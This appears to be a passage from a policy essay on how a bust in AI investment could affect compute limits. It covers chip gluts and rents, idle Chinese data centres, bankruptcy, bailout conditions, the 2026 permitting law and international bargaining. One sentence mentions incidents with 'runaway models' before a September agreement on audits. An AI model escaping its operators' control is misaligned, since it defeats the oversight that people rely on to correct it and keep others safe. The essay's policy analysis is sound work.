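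For developers without long contracts, the savings could be very large. In November 2026 Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which are roughly as fast as H100s at the calculations used in training. Running at 40% of full speed, such a cluster would take about 14 hours to pass the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations, and less than 12 days to match the estimated computation used to train GPT-4. The longer run would cost about $69 million at the owner's asking price of $5 per chip per hour. If the price fell to $1, it would cost about $14 million, which many universities and medium-sized companies could afford.

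### Why chips are not fibre

Harvard Business School economist Shane Greenstein doubts that AI data centres would be of much use after a crash. In Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, Greenstein argues that they may last only three to five years and that their chips are poor at most other kinds of computing. Many are in remote places with cheap land and power, which makes them slow to respond to distant users. If funding for training bigger models ran out, many could have no use.

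The point about distance seems weak for most current uses of AI. A reader of the article replied that a signal takes about 51 milliseconds to travel from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, while ChatGPT took around 530 milliseconds to begin an answer. Greenstein is right that the chips are specialised, but this matters more to lenders than to negotiators, because a chip that is useless for storing files or running a payroll can still train AI, which is what limits are meant to restrict.

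The data centre Colossus 1 shows how capacity can move between AI developers. Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres and using the site's mix of chips. Anthropic then rented it for $1.25 billion a month. This happened during a boom, when almost any working data centre could find a tenant, so it is less clear what would have happened in a slump.

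Greenstein's estimate that chips last three to five years is more important. Fibre stays usable for decades, but a glut of chips would shrink fairly quickly if nobody bought new ones. The decline would be uneven, because shipments have grown so fast that most chips are young. In June 2026 JPMorgan estimated shipments of 10.1 million AI chips in 2025, 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. If sales stopped at the end of 2027, almost half the chips from those three years would be less than a year old. With a five-year life, these newest chips would keep working until 2032.

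Buildings and grid connections last much longer than chips. Some of the fibre laid around 2000 probably never carried any traffic, because companies later pulled better fibre through ducts that had been left empty. A data centre with its own power supply could be reused in a similar way after a bust. When investment recovered, its owner could install new chips without waiting years for a building and a grid connection. A ban on new data centres would not prevent this, so a ban meant to slow AI would also need to limit chips.

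Carlotta Perez, an economist at University College London who studies technological revolutions, has a different objection. Railways and the internet gave businesses access to far more customers, which is why they remained valuable after their investors had lost money. Perez thinks AI data centres are production capacity, more like very expensive steel plants. On this view, a bust would leave society with unprofitable data centres and none of the wider benefits of a new network.

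Perez may well be right about the economic benefits, but steel plants also stay in use after their owners fail. When the American steelmaker LTV collapsed in 2001, the investor Wilbur Ross bought its closed mills cheaply and restarted them the next year. Whether data centres count as infrastructure doesn't matter much for AI limits, because their next owners would have the same reason to run them either way.

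### Whether chips were idle in late 2026

The rental market gave little sign of a glut until late November. On its earnings call that month, Nvidia told investors that cloud companies were running at full capacity. Customers renewing multi-year leases on its older Hopper chips, which include the H100, were paying twice the original price, according to DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026). Nvidia had an obvious interest in saying so, but rental indices also showed prices rising. Between early September and early December, the hourly rent on a B200 rose from $6.38 to $8.92 on Ornn's index and from $5.52 to $6.62 on SemiAnalysis's.

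A provider could recover the cost of its chips in about nine months at these rents, according to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026). This fits the earlier example, since nine months of continuous rental would bring in $43,000 to $59,000 for a chip that cost about $50,000.

The first clear price cuts came in the last week of November. SpaceX lowered its hourly price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, from about $15 per chip to between $10 and $12 (Parekh, 2026, *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*). Large customers already paid about that much, so the cut mainly removed a premium that small customers had paid because chips were scarce. Parekh and 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金* (2026) both report that Anthropic decided to give up the 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX then advertised for early 2027.

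Other rents were falling too. By the end of November, Ornn's index for the B300, a newer chip than the B200, was 24% below its mid-October peak. SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for the B300 and the related GB300 fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most types of contract. It attributed this to new supply rather than weaker demand. Nvidia and its partners were adding more than 600 megawatts of capacity, mostly for leases of one to three years, and SpaceX was building up to 3 gigawatts. New American export rules had also forced the owners of about 300 megawatts to seek replacements for their overseas customers.

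Finn Puklowski, who runs a neocloud, gives a larger estimate in InternetUA's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026), suggesting that a gigawatt of capacity might return to the market after providers cut ties with Chinese customers. Puklowski thinks this is too little to cause an extreme glut. A gigawatt would run about half a million B200s at 2 kilowatts each, or roughly 3% of JPMorgan's estimate of the AI chips shipped in 2026.

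SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied to SemiAnalysis that rents were falling for clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips with slow connections, but still rising steeply for large, well-connected clusters. SpaceX was itself trying to rent GB300s so that it could reserve its newest data centre for training. Musk has a financial interest in this claim because he has chips to rent out. If he is right, the spare capacity in late 2026 was the kind least useful for training the largest models.

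Rents are also a poor measure of how much chips are used, because someone can pay for a chip and leave it idle. On 3 December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to find other tenants for servers they had rented. A few days earlier, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* had described a "sudden overhang of supply." The reports suggest that some companies had committed to more compute than they needed, which high rents could hide for as long as their contracts lasted. Neither report shows that a large share of chips was unused.

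The developers' finances were a more serious warning. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) shows that chip rents rose in 2026 while the price of tokens, the units of text that developers charge customers for, fell sharply. Cheaper tokens led people to use AI more, but growth in spending on AI still slowed. Developers cannot keep paying more for chips while charging less for tokens unless each chip produces many more tokens. If they run out of money, demand for chips could fall much faster than rents did in November.

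The evidence up to early December therefore suggests that a severe shortage was easing. The 10% fall in November was far smaller than the 91% fall at which the B200 in the example would stop being worth running.

### China's underused data centres

China had a problem with idle computing capacity in 2024 and 2025. Its companies and local governments had announced more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese reports that as much as 80% of the newly built capacity was unused. The monthly rent for a server with eight H100s had dropped from about 180,000 yuan to 75,000 yuan.

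This is a problem for the running-cost argument, which holds only if owners can find customers able to use the chips. Even the lower rent, about $1.77 an hour for each chip, was many times the cost of electricity, so owners had good reason to keep the chips busy. But some of the builders had no experience with AI and had connected their chips badly. Others had built in remote provinces for training, just as demand was shifting towards running models for users, or had bought Chinese chips that worked poorly with common AI software. Many projects also existed mainly to meet local governments' targets or attract subsidies, and owners with state support faced less pressure from lenders to sell.

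The Chinese government restricted new construction and looked for ways to use existing data centres. Reuters reported in July 2025 that those in the west of the country were using only 20–30% of their capacity. The national planning agency reviewed the industry and began requiring proof that new data centres would have a power supply and enough customers. Developers or officials had cancelled more than 100 projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023. The industry ministry was also working with the state telecom companies on a national network for selling surplus compute, which it hoped to connect by 2028.

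Even China's government, which could order companies to close data centres, preferred to find users for them. Its experience shows that a state may be willing to limit construction to avoid waste while trying hard to increase the use of existing chips. New American rules in November 2026 gave Beijing another reason to increase that use, since they stopped Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centres.

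An American glut would probably leave less capacity completely idle than China's, because most of the chips would be Nvidia's, which developers everywhere know how to use, and private lenders would want their money back. But small clusters with poor connections could still end up idle, like those in China.

### Whether bankruptcies would scatter the chips

A treaty that limits training depends on inspectors knowing where the chips are. Bankruptcy makes chips harder to track, because creditors want the highest price and may get it by selling a data centre's contents in small lots. If a neocloud with 50,000 H100s failed and its creditors sold the chips in lots of sixteen, each of the 3,125 lots would be just small enough to escape registration under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

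In September 2022 the cryptocurrency Ethereum stopped using graphics chips to verify transactions, and miners sold large numbers of them second-hand. Officials had no reason to record who bought them. Most were consumer chips, but the sales show how widely computing hardware can spread once its owners no longer need it.

Scattered chips are much less useful for training, since the chips in a training run must constantly exchange results. Reaching 10²⁴ operations in a month would take nearly 400 H100s, so a secret developer would have to buy about 24 of the groups and connect them without anyone noticing. Older chips are the most likely to go untracked, because newer hardware is harder to move and hide. Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72 that weigh more than a tonne, need liquid cooling and use over 100 kilowatts, while an ordinary data centre can house a few H100 servers.

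How much this matters depends on the limit. Mihir Kshirsagar, who studies technology policy at Princeton, argues in *When it all comes crashing down* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists) that cheap three-year-old chips would not help newcomers challenge the technology giants, which can afford the latest ones. That would help a treaty that restricts only the largest training runs, because few companies could attempt them. The draft treaty's threshold is far lower, so old chips could be enough to exceed it.

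### Whether bankruptcies would concentrate the chips

Failures can also leave an industry with fewer owners. After the telecom bust, the network company Level 3 bought several weakened competitors, including Global Crossing in 2011, and another company later bought Level 3. Noam expected telecom to become an oligopoly with repeated booms and busts.

The hyperscalers would be the obvious buyers of failed neoclouds' data centres. They have income from other businesses, and the sites come with power supplies that are hard to get elsewhere. Some of their executives also believe that AI will eventually be worth far more than investors think, so they may buy when others are selling. Transformer suggests that companies with enough money and conviction could buy compute for a small fraction of its cost and perhaps speed up their research, although it expects a crash to delay progress overall.

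Inspectors could verify a treaty more easily if five companies owned the chips than if a hundred did, because large companies keep detailed records and cannot easily move a data centre that uses as much power as a city. But each of the five could assemble enough chips for a very large training run. Each would also have more money to spend on fighting a cap, which might make a treaty harder to pass.

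A bust could easily concentrate most of the world's compute in fewer places while scattering older chips. Large companies would want the sites with plenty of power and the newest chips, and might sell off older servers to make room. Inspectors would then have fewer major sites to check, but would lose track of a growing number of old chips. A limit that applied only to very large training runs would work better than before, while one that also covered smaller runs would be harder to enforce.

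Governments could influence where the chips go by reviewing the sales. Hutchison Whampoa, a Hong Kong company, and ST Telemedia planned to buy the bankrupt Global Crossing, but Hutchison withdrew in 2003 after American officials raised security concerns. ST Telemedia went ahead alone after signing an agreement that let US agencies visit the network's operations centre at very short notice. A similar review could require the buyers of a bankrupt data centre to register its chips, report resales and accept inspections. Officials would need the legal power to do this before the first large bankruptcy, because creditors would not want to wait for a legislature to debate it.

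### A public cloud from failed data centres

A government could also buy the data centres itself. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) proposes that Congress use some of them to build a public cloud, a government-run service that rents out or provides computing power. Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group, wrote it as a plan for Congress so that lawmakers would not have to improvise after a crash.

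Ramzanali expects that neoclouds and the separate companies set up to own data centres could become insolvent, and that courts might auction their assets at very low prices. Congress could authorise the national laboratories and state computing centres to buy them. Scientists could then use the computing power through the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that already gives researchers access to public and commercial computers. The programme's critics worried that relying on commercial providers would strengthen the hyperscalers, which public ownership would avoid. Ramzanali warns that government bidders must avoid driving up the prices.

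The proposal is about public benefit and competition, so it does not cover how a public cloud would fit with international limits. Public ownership would make some limits easier to enforce at home, because the government could refuse to run a training job that exceeded a cap. It would also keep the chips in use and create a new group of scientists and officials who depended on them.

Other countries might not find American public ownership reassuring. The Department of Energy, which oversees most of the national laboratories, is also responsible for designing nuclear weapons, and some of its laboratories do both civilian and weapons research. China would probably want the same inspections of a publicly owned cloud as of a private one, and the United States might be more reluctant to allow them.

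A government that wanted less compute in the world could instead buy chips and destroy them. At $10,500 each, the price in the earlier example, a million B200s would cost $10.5 billion, about what the four largest hyperscalers spent on capital investment every five days in the third quarter of 2026. However, the purchases would raise the price of the remaining chips, and manufacturers would respond by making more. The purchases would therefore lastingly reduce the world's compute only if governments also limited chip production.

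## Government rescues and the conditions attached to them

A government can also step in before a company fails, by lending it money, guaranteeing its debts or buying its shares. This could make limits on AI harder to agree, because the government would then have a financial stake in the industry it was supposed to restrain. But a company that needs public money to survive can't easily refuse conditions, which could include limits it has resisted for years.

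The rescues of 2008 and 2009 provide some evidence for both effects. They also suggest that governments get the toughest conditions from companies they could let fail without serious wider damage. If so, a rescue during an economy-wide crash is an unpromising way to obtain limits on AI.

### What a government wants after a rescue

Suppose a government pays $20 billion for a fifth of a struggling AI developer, valuing the company at $100 billion. If agreeing to a cap on training would cut that value to $70 billion, the government's stake would lose $6 billion. This is trivial next to annual US federal spending of about $7 trillion. It could still matter politically, because opponents of the rescue would call the $6 billion a loss to taxpayers, and officials who had defended it would want to show a profit.

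A government that rescues an AI company with a loan should be less likely to end up defending scaling than one that buys shares or guarantees leases. A government with shares gains whenever the company becomes more valuable, so it has a reason to want growth. A government that guarantees the lease payments on a new data centre needs the tenant to find enough customers to fill it. A lender gains nothing from growth once the company can repay, and might prefer a borrower that does not bet everything on a bigger model.

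The Trump administration has favoured taking shares in companies. In August 2025 it took just under 10% of the American chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using money the government had already set aside to subsidise chipmaking. Several quantum-computing companies were reportedly discussing similar deals that October. The government promised to be a passive shareholder in Intel, but it can buy another 5% cheaply if the company gives up majority control of its factories, which encourages Intel to keep making chips. Intel makes few of the chips that train AI, so the deal is weak evidence about limits on training, but it shows what this administration asks for when it has bargaining power.

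A company near bankruptcy should accept almost any rescue condition that leaves its shares worth something, but only if it believes the government would otherwise let it fail. If everyone knows that its collapse would cause a depression, it can refuse the condition and wait for the money.

### The bank rescue of 2008

In September 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the Bush administration asked Congress for $700 billion to buy bad mortgage assets. The plan was very unpopular. Casey and Posner's *A Framework for Bailout Regulation* (2016) cites a report that Senator Barbara Boxer received nearly 17,000 emails about it, almost all opposed. On 29 September the House of Representatives rejected the bill by 228 votes to 205, and the S&P 500 fell 8.8% that day. The Senate added tax breaks worth more than $100 billion and a higher limit on deposit insurance, and the House passed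 the new version by 263 to 171 on 3 October.

The Treasury soon decided to buy bank shares instead of mortgage assets. On 13 October it summoned the heads of nine large banks and told them to take a combined $125 billion. It eventually put about $245 billion into banks and got back about $275 billion.

The conditions were mild. Banks paid the government a 5% dividend, which would rise to 9% after five years, and needed permission to increase dividends to other shareholders. They could not give departing executives large payoffs, and in February 2009 Congress added tighter limits on bonuses. Nothing required banks to lend more or shrink. The Treasury wanted strong banks to take the money too, so that accepting it would not mark a bank as troubled, and strong banks would have resisted harsh terms.

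Most of the conditions also ended when a bank repaid the money. Ten of the largest banks wanted to repay partly to escape the limits on pay, and in June 2009 they got permission to return $68 billion. A cap on training attached to a loan could end in the same way, just when the developer could afford larger training runs.

The biggest American banks grew after the rescue. The assets of the top five rose from about 43% of annual US output before the crisis to 56% at the end of 2011. Some of this growth came from takeovers of failing competitors, which officials had encouraged. In May 2010 the Senate voted 61–33 against capping the size of banks. The Treasury had opposed the cap, and one of its senior officials told *New York* magazine that it would probably have passed with the administration's support.

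Government ownership may have had little to do with this, although it looks like a government protecting an industry it had rescued. By May 2010 most of the largest banks had repaid the Treasury, although the Treasury was still selling its shares in Citigroup. Officials also argued that making banks hold more capital was more important than making them smaller.

In Europe, some rescued banks had to shrink. The British government put £45.5 billion into Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) and ended up owning more than 80% of it. The European Commission, which polices subsidies by EU governments, approved the rescue on condition that RBS sell its insurance business and more than 300 branches. The Commission also required Germany's Commerzbank to cut its balance sheet by about 45%. RBS's assets fell by more than half in six years, but the bank had wanted to shed many of them anyway. The sale of the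 branches fell through.

The European Commission's power over subsidies came from a treaty that governments had signed decades earlier. It had not invested in these banks, so it had no money to recover from them. An international agreement on AI could work the same way by requiring governments to attach compute limits to any rescue, but they would have to sign it before the crash.

### The car rescue and the fuel-economy agreement

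General Motors (GM) and Chrysler ran short of cash in the same crisis. House Democrats wanted a bill that would lend them money on the condition that they drop their lawsuits against state limits on greenhouse-gas emissions from cars, but gave up that condition after the White House objected. The bill passed the House in December 2008 but failed in the Senate, where it won 52 of the 60 votes it needed. President Bush then lent the two companies $17.4 billion from the bank rescue fund.

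The Obama administration imposed much harsher terms on the carmakers than the banks had faced. In March 2009 it rejected GM's and Chrysler's recovery plans and made GM's chief executive resign. Both companies went through bankruptcy, which wiped out their shareholders. GM agreed to close or idle 14 factories and emerged with the US government owning 61%. The Italian carmaker Fiat, which took over management of Chrysler, could earn an extra 5% of the company by building a 40-mile-per-gallon car in the United States.

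One reason for the difference may be that the government could more plausibly have let a carmaker fail. Obama's advisers were almost evenly split over whether to save Chrysler, but nobody in the administration was as willing to let Citigroup fail.

On 19 May 2009, with Chrysler in bankruptcy and GM less than two weeks away from it, ten carmakers joined Obama in supporting a national standard of 35.5 miles per gallon for new vehicles by 2016. A 2007 law had required only 35 by 2020. The carmakers also agreed to drop their lawsuits against California's emissions rules. House Democrats had tried and failed to make this a condition of the rescue loans.

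The rescue alone doesn't explain why all ten carmakers signed, since only GM and Chrysler were living on government rescue loans. The law gave all of them, including Ford, Toyota and BMW, a strong reason to sign. California had passed limits on greenhouse gases from cars in 2002, and thirteen other states had adopted them. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the federal government could regulate these gases too, and carmakers lost cases against the state rules in Vermont and California. The Bush administration had refused California the permission it needed to enforce its limits, but Obama ordered a review of that decision within a week of taking office.

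Carmakers therefore expected strict state rules, new federal rules or both. The agreement gave them one national standard, and California promised to accept any car that met it.

A second agreement supports the legal explanation. In July 2011, thirteen carmakers backed a target of 54.5 miles per gallon by 2025. GM was profitable again and the Treasury had just sold its last shares in Chrysler, but the carmakers still wanted to avoid differing state and federal rules.

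The rescue probably still helped in 2009. GM and Chrysler sold about a third of new cars in the United States in 2008, and they could hardly keep suing over emissions while they needed government loans to survive the month. Their dependence on the loans weakened the industry's resistance and may have brought the agreement forward.

Owning GM does not seem to have turned the government against the standard, which it finalized in April 2010 while it still held 61% of the company. It did spend about $3 billion in 2009 to revive car sales, through discounts for people who traded in old cars for more efficient ones. But it did not hold its GM shares until they reached the roughly $53 taxpayers needed to break even. The Treasury sold the last of them in December 2013 at around $40.

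This is encouraging for people who want limits on AI, but a compute cap seems harder to attach to a rescue than a fuel standard. A fuel standard lets a company sell as many cars as it likes, so the government could want GM both to grow and to comply. A compute cap would restrict the growth of the models themselves, which is what many investors in an AI developer are paying for. Conditions such as safety tests or chip inspections seem more realistic because, like the fuel standard, they let a company expand. They would also be useful later, because enforcing a cap requires inspectors.

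As the midterm campaign showed, much of the AI industry would like a single set of national rules to replace state laws, similar to what the carmakers got. Congress could offer this in exchange for federal limits on training. But the carmakers accepted that kind of bargain because courts had upheld state rules they feared. With or without a bust, AI companies would need to fear state laws just as much to accept one.

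### Overt and covert help for AI

A government that wants to avoid another unpopular rescue can help in less visible ways. After the rescue of America's savings and loan institutions, small banks that mainly lent for housing, the law professor Cheryl Block argued in *Overt and Covert Bailouts* (1992) that special tax breaks and relief from burdensome regulation can also be bailouts of a sort. Overt bailouts give cash, loans or guarantees, while covert ones, which can also include protection from competition, hide who benefits and why.

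Block also distinguished bailouts from subsidies. A subsidy encourages an activity the government favours, often whether or not the recipient is in trouble, while a bailout is meant to stop a company or industry from collapsing. By this definition, most of the measures of 2025 and 2026 seem to help AI companies without being bailouts.

The best-known proposal, an overt federal guarantee, came from OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar. On 5 November 2025, she suggested that a federal "backstop" could make it cheaper to borrow for data centres. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, replied the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI, arguing that the United States had at least five major developers of frontier models and that others would replace any that failed. Friar said that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, said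 that the company did not want government guarantees for its data centres.

However, OpenAI had written to the White House a few days earlier, asking it to widen tax credits to cover AI data centres and to offer grants and loan guarantees to the manufacturers that supply them. Later that month, Sacks said that AI investment accounted for about half of economic growth and that the country could not afford a reversal. His position is hard to reconcile with a willingness to let the whole industry fail, even if any single company could be allowed to fail.

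In July 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made some data-centre debt easier to sell. Owners of data centres can raise money by issuing bonds that they repay from rent, which is called securitisation. After the 2008 crisis, Congress required the issuers of many such bonds to keep generally 5% of the risk, to give them a reason to avoid selling bad debt. *Data centre securitisation* (Stan, 2026) explains that the law firm Latham & Watkins asked the SEC's staff whether this rule covered certain data-centre bonds. The firm argued that it did not, because a mortgage turns into cash and disappears when the borrower repays it, whereas the owner of a data centre still has a building after repaying the bonds. The staff agreed within six days.

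The SEC staff's letter has no legal force, but issuers can now sell data-center bonds with fewer protections for investors. Trapanick and Carpenter (2026) report in *SEC Exempts Data-Center Bonds From Key Securitization Rules* that the letter also exempts the bonds from disclosures that similar deals require. Latham & Watkins says the exemption removes unnecessary costs. Critics say it helps risky debt spread through the financial system. If the critics are right, the letter makes a future rescue more likely, because more savers and lenders would lose money in a bust.

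On 12 November 2026, during the sell-off, officials from President Trump's AI task force recommended that agencies ease their liability policies to encourage companies to disclose security incidents, according to Eastland's *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (2026). Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026) describes at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility for companies that voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities in good faith. The task force had taken a harder line only a month earlier, when it warned developers to report incidents or face unspecified consequences, according to 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究* (2026).

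In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), who are critics of the industry, see the recommendation as protection for AI developers whose systems have been involved in high-profile hacks. Their reading is possible, but the recommendation applied more widely, to companies affected by AI-driven attacks, and it asked for something in return. Inspectors under an international agreement would need to know about accidents, so a policy that led companies to report more of them could make limits easier to enforce.

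| Measure | Form of help | Meant to save a failing company? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal stake in Intel (August 2025) | Overt: money for shares | Partly, since Intel was making losses | In force |
| Guarantee for AI data-centre debt (November 2025) | Overt: guarantee | No | White House rejected it |
| SEC staff letter on data-centre bonds (July 2026) | Looser rules | No | In use, without legal force |
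| Easier cyber liability (November 2026) | Looser enforcement | No | Recommendation to agencies |
| Permitting law (December 2026) | Looser rules | No | Law |

A company that needs a loan has to ask for it, and the government can then set conditions. When the government helps covertly, by loosening a rule for a whole industry, it may have no such opportunity to demand a compute cap, because no company has to ask for the change in the same way.

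AI companies can also accept commitments when they don't need a rescue. In late September, with share prices close to their record, Trump signed a non-binding agreement with the heads of Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta that supported outside audits and safeguards against dangerous model behaviour. The agreement followed a series of incidents with runaway models and growing public fear of a catastrophe. Neither financial trouble nor an offer of public money seems to have prompted it.

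### The permitting law

The most important of the 2026 measures is the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which speeds up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects. The Senate passed it 62–33 on 19 November, the House passed it 249–176 on 1 December, and Trump signed it two days later. According to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026), opponents now have 150 days, rather than years, to challenge a project's environmental review in court. Only people who commented during the public consultation can sue. A court that finds a mistake must send the review back to the agency for correction and can no longer cancel the project's approval.

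Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, considers this very much a data-centre law because a shortage of power is the biggest obstacle to bringing new AI infrastructure into use. Data centres are not the law's main subject, but Blum mentions a programme to advise local governments on them and provisions meant to make developers pay for their own power.

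Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer call BAAJA a covert bailout. They think the industry wanted lasting protection before Democrats took control of Congress in January. In *Permitting the AI Bubble*, Johnson (2026) matches parts of the bill to three requests in a letter from a coalition that wanted data centres built faster. The coalition had asked for shorter environmental reviews, weaker state powers to block projects over water quality, and quicker approval of transmission lines. The environmental group Earthjustice Action objected that the bill weakened environmental protections and gave Trump more power with less accountability.

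Supporters of the bill had reasons unrelated to rescuing AI companies. Wind and solar farms need long transmission lines to carry electricity from the windiest and sunniest regions to cities, and those lines are hard to get approved. Two of the bill's four authors, Sheldon Whitehouse and Martin Heinrich, were Democrats (Crosby and Sims, *Fossil fuels get guarantees. Renewables get promises*, 2026). Labour unions and renewable-energy companies welcomed the bill, and 46 House Democrats voted for it. The climate group Evergreen Action titled its 2026 piece on the bill *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill, Not a Pro Data Center Bill*.

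Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) argues that the bill would do something for data centres but was not simply a gift to them. Within hours of the bill's release, opponents planned to link it to data centres because they were so unpopular. In Heatmap's polling, 71% of Americans would oppose one near their home, up from 42% a year earlier.

BAAJA does not look like a bailout in Block's sense. Versions of permitting reform had stalled in Congress for decades, and this one was the subject of a press conference on 30 September, a week before share prices peaked. It benefits profitable and failing companies alike, so it is closer to a general subsidy for construction, which the AI industry happens to need.

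Even so, BAAJA could make international limits harder to agree. Cheaper and faster access to power makes more data centres worth building, so a cap on construction would cost the industry more. Blum reports that the law also makes it harder for an administration to withdraw permits, which a future president might otherwise have done to slow construction before a treaty was ready. Congress passed the law during the sell-off, four weeks after the votes against data centres in the midterms, so falling share prices had not stopped lawmakers from helping companies to build.

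### The campaign against rescues

Opponents of a bailout started organising well before any AI company asked for one. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) both work with the Revolving Door Project, a group that scrutinises the executive branch. In August, their article *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* argued that Obama had wasted a great political opportunity by appearing to save the bankers and leave everyone else to cope alone. They wanted Democrats to refuse to repeat this for Altman and Elon Musk. On 20 November, the group called on Democrats to rule out public money for the industry under any circumstances. Scherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, written for the Open Markets Institute, had earlier made a similar case, urging policymakers to prepare to resist the industry's demands.

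The campaign then gained the support of Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, where many of the largest AI companies are based. He published "No AI Company Is Too Big to Fail" in the *Wall Street Journal*. In a note on 19 November summarising the article, he called AI a systemic risk to the economy and said that Congress must make clear there would be no taxpayer-funded bailout. Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026) cites a Semafor report that he would introduce a resolution to this effect. Semafor took the plan as a sign that Democrats expected attacks on AI companies' finances to appeal to voters.

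Many conservatives dislike bailouts too. Two-thirds of House Republicans voted against the first bank rescue bill in 2008, and Senate Republicans blocked the loans to carmakers later that year. Sacks made a standard free-market argument in his reply to OpenAI, saying that competitors should replace a company that fails. An overt rescue of a single AI developer would therefore face opponents in both parties.

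If these opponents succeed, the government would not own shares in AI companies and would have less reason to defend their growth, but it would also lose the chance to demand limits in exchange for money. Campaigners who mainly want to protect taxpayers would not prefer a rescue with strict conditions to no rescue, but someone who wants international limits might, particularly if a richer competitor would otherwise buy the failed company's chips and keep training.

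A ban on overt bailouts could also encourage covert ones. Block expected indirect help to continue even if Congress eliminated direct help (*Measuring the True Cost of Government Bailout*). This might be the worst outcome for AI limits, since the industry would receive help and the government would get nothing in return.

### Whether a promise of no bailout would last

A government can easily keep a promise not to rescue a company if the company's failure would do little harm to anyone else. Suppose an AI company's failure would cost the economy $30 billion, a rescue would cost taxpayers $20 billion, and breaking the promise would do the government political damage worth another $50 billion. The government will let the company fail. If the failure would also bring down lenders and cost the economy $500 billion, the government will probably break its promise.

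The American government has often rescued companies after its officials suggested that it would not or should not. In 1991 the Federal Aviation Administration said that direct aid to airlines would probably do more harm than good, as Block recorded the following year. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress gave airlines $5 billion in cash and offered up to $10 billion in loan guarantees, and it helped them again in 2020. Block also cites a 1990 statement by Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, that the authorities would probably not save even the largest securities firms. In 2008 the Federal Reserve lent $29 billion to help JPMorgan buy one of them, Bear Stearns.

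Writing a no-bailout promise into law does not seem to make it credible. When Congress passed the Dodd-Frank financial reforms in 2010, Obama said Americans would never again have to pay for Wall Street's mistakes. In *Financial regulatory systems fragmented and unprepared for next crisis, says bailout expert*, Martin (2012) quotes Block as saying such assertions "simply are not credible", even in a statute, because the failure of some company or industry may one day be too damaging to allow. In March 2023, regulators protected every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank, including those far above the legal limit on insurance, although they charged the cost to other banks.

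Governments sometimes refuse to rescue failing companies. The United States let WorldCom and many other telecom companies go bankrupt, since the losses fell mainly on their investors. A bust confined to the AI sector would be similar, so the government would probably keep a promise not to bail companies out. Schiff's resolution would make a rescue a little more embarrassing, but a later Congress could ignore it.

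The government would find it much harder to avoid intervening in an economy-wide crash. It would most likely first rescue the banks, insurers and funds that had lent to data centres, because their failure would spread the damage furthest. It could then claim to have kept its promise not to save AI companies. Schiff also wants to rule out help for wealthy investors, but the funds that hold their money may also manage ordinary people's pensions, and officials would have little time to separate the two.

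Rescuing lenders would give the government indirect influence over AI. Officials could make inspection of a bankrupt data centre's chips a condition of rescuing its lender, instead of reviewing each sale of the chips. Lenders would lose some money because fewer buyers would bid, but far less than they would lose in bankruptcy. The danger is that officials would ask for very little in return, as they did with the banks in October 2008, when they were anxious to get the money out quickly.

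The government would be best placed to impose strict conditions if it faced a failure like Chrysler's, painful enough that it wanted to prevent it but not so dangerous that it had to. The failure of a large AI developer with many customers might be such a case if the developer's lenders could survive the loss. The government might also want to stop a foreign buyer from acquiring the developer's models, which would make a rescue more likely but a threat to refuse one less believable.

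Any conditions would have to be ready in advance. In a later article (2012), Block recommended that policymakers develop a fair and open process for rescues, since pretending to abolish them would not work. The earlier article had acknowledged that companies take more risks if published rules lead them to expect help. Conditions that companies dislike might partly offset this. A developer would have a reason to borrow less if it knew that public money would come with inspectors in its data centres and a limit on its next training run.

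## How a slump changes bargaining between rival governments

Even if a bust persuaded Congress to accept a cap on AI training, an international agreement would still need the Chinese government's support. Chinese leaders might have a reason to wait, because an American bust would give their companies a chance to catch up.

The closest historical parallel, the naval treaties between the world wars, is only partly encouraging. In 1930, early in the Great Depression, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their warships, in part to save money. In 1933, with the Depression near its worst, the United States started building warships to create jobs.

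### Two sets of people to satisfy

The political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). A national leader bargains with foreign governments but also needs approval at home from legislators, ministries, companies and anyone else who could block the deal. Putnam called all the agreements that would win approval at home a country's win-set. A deal is possible only if the countries' win-sets overlap.

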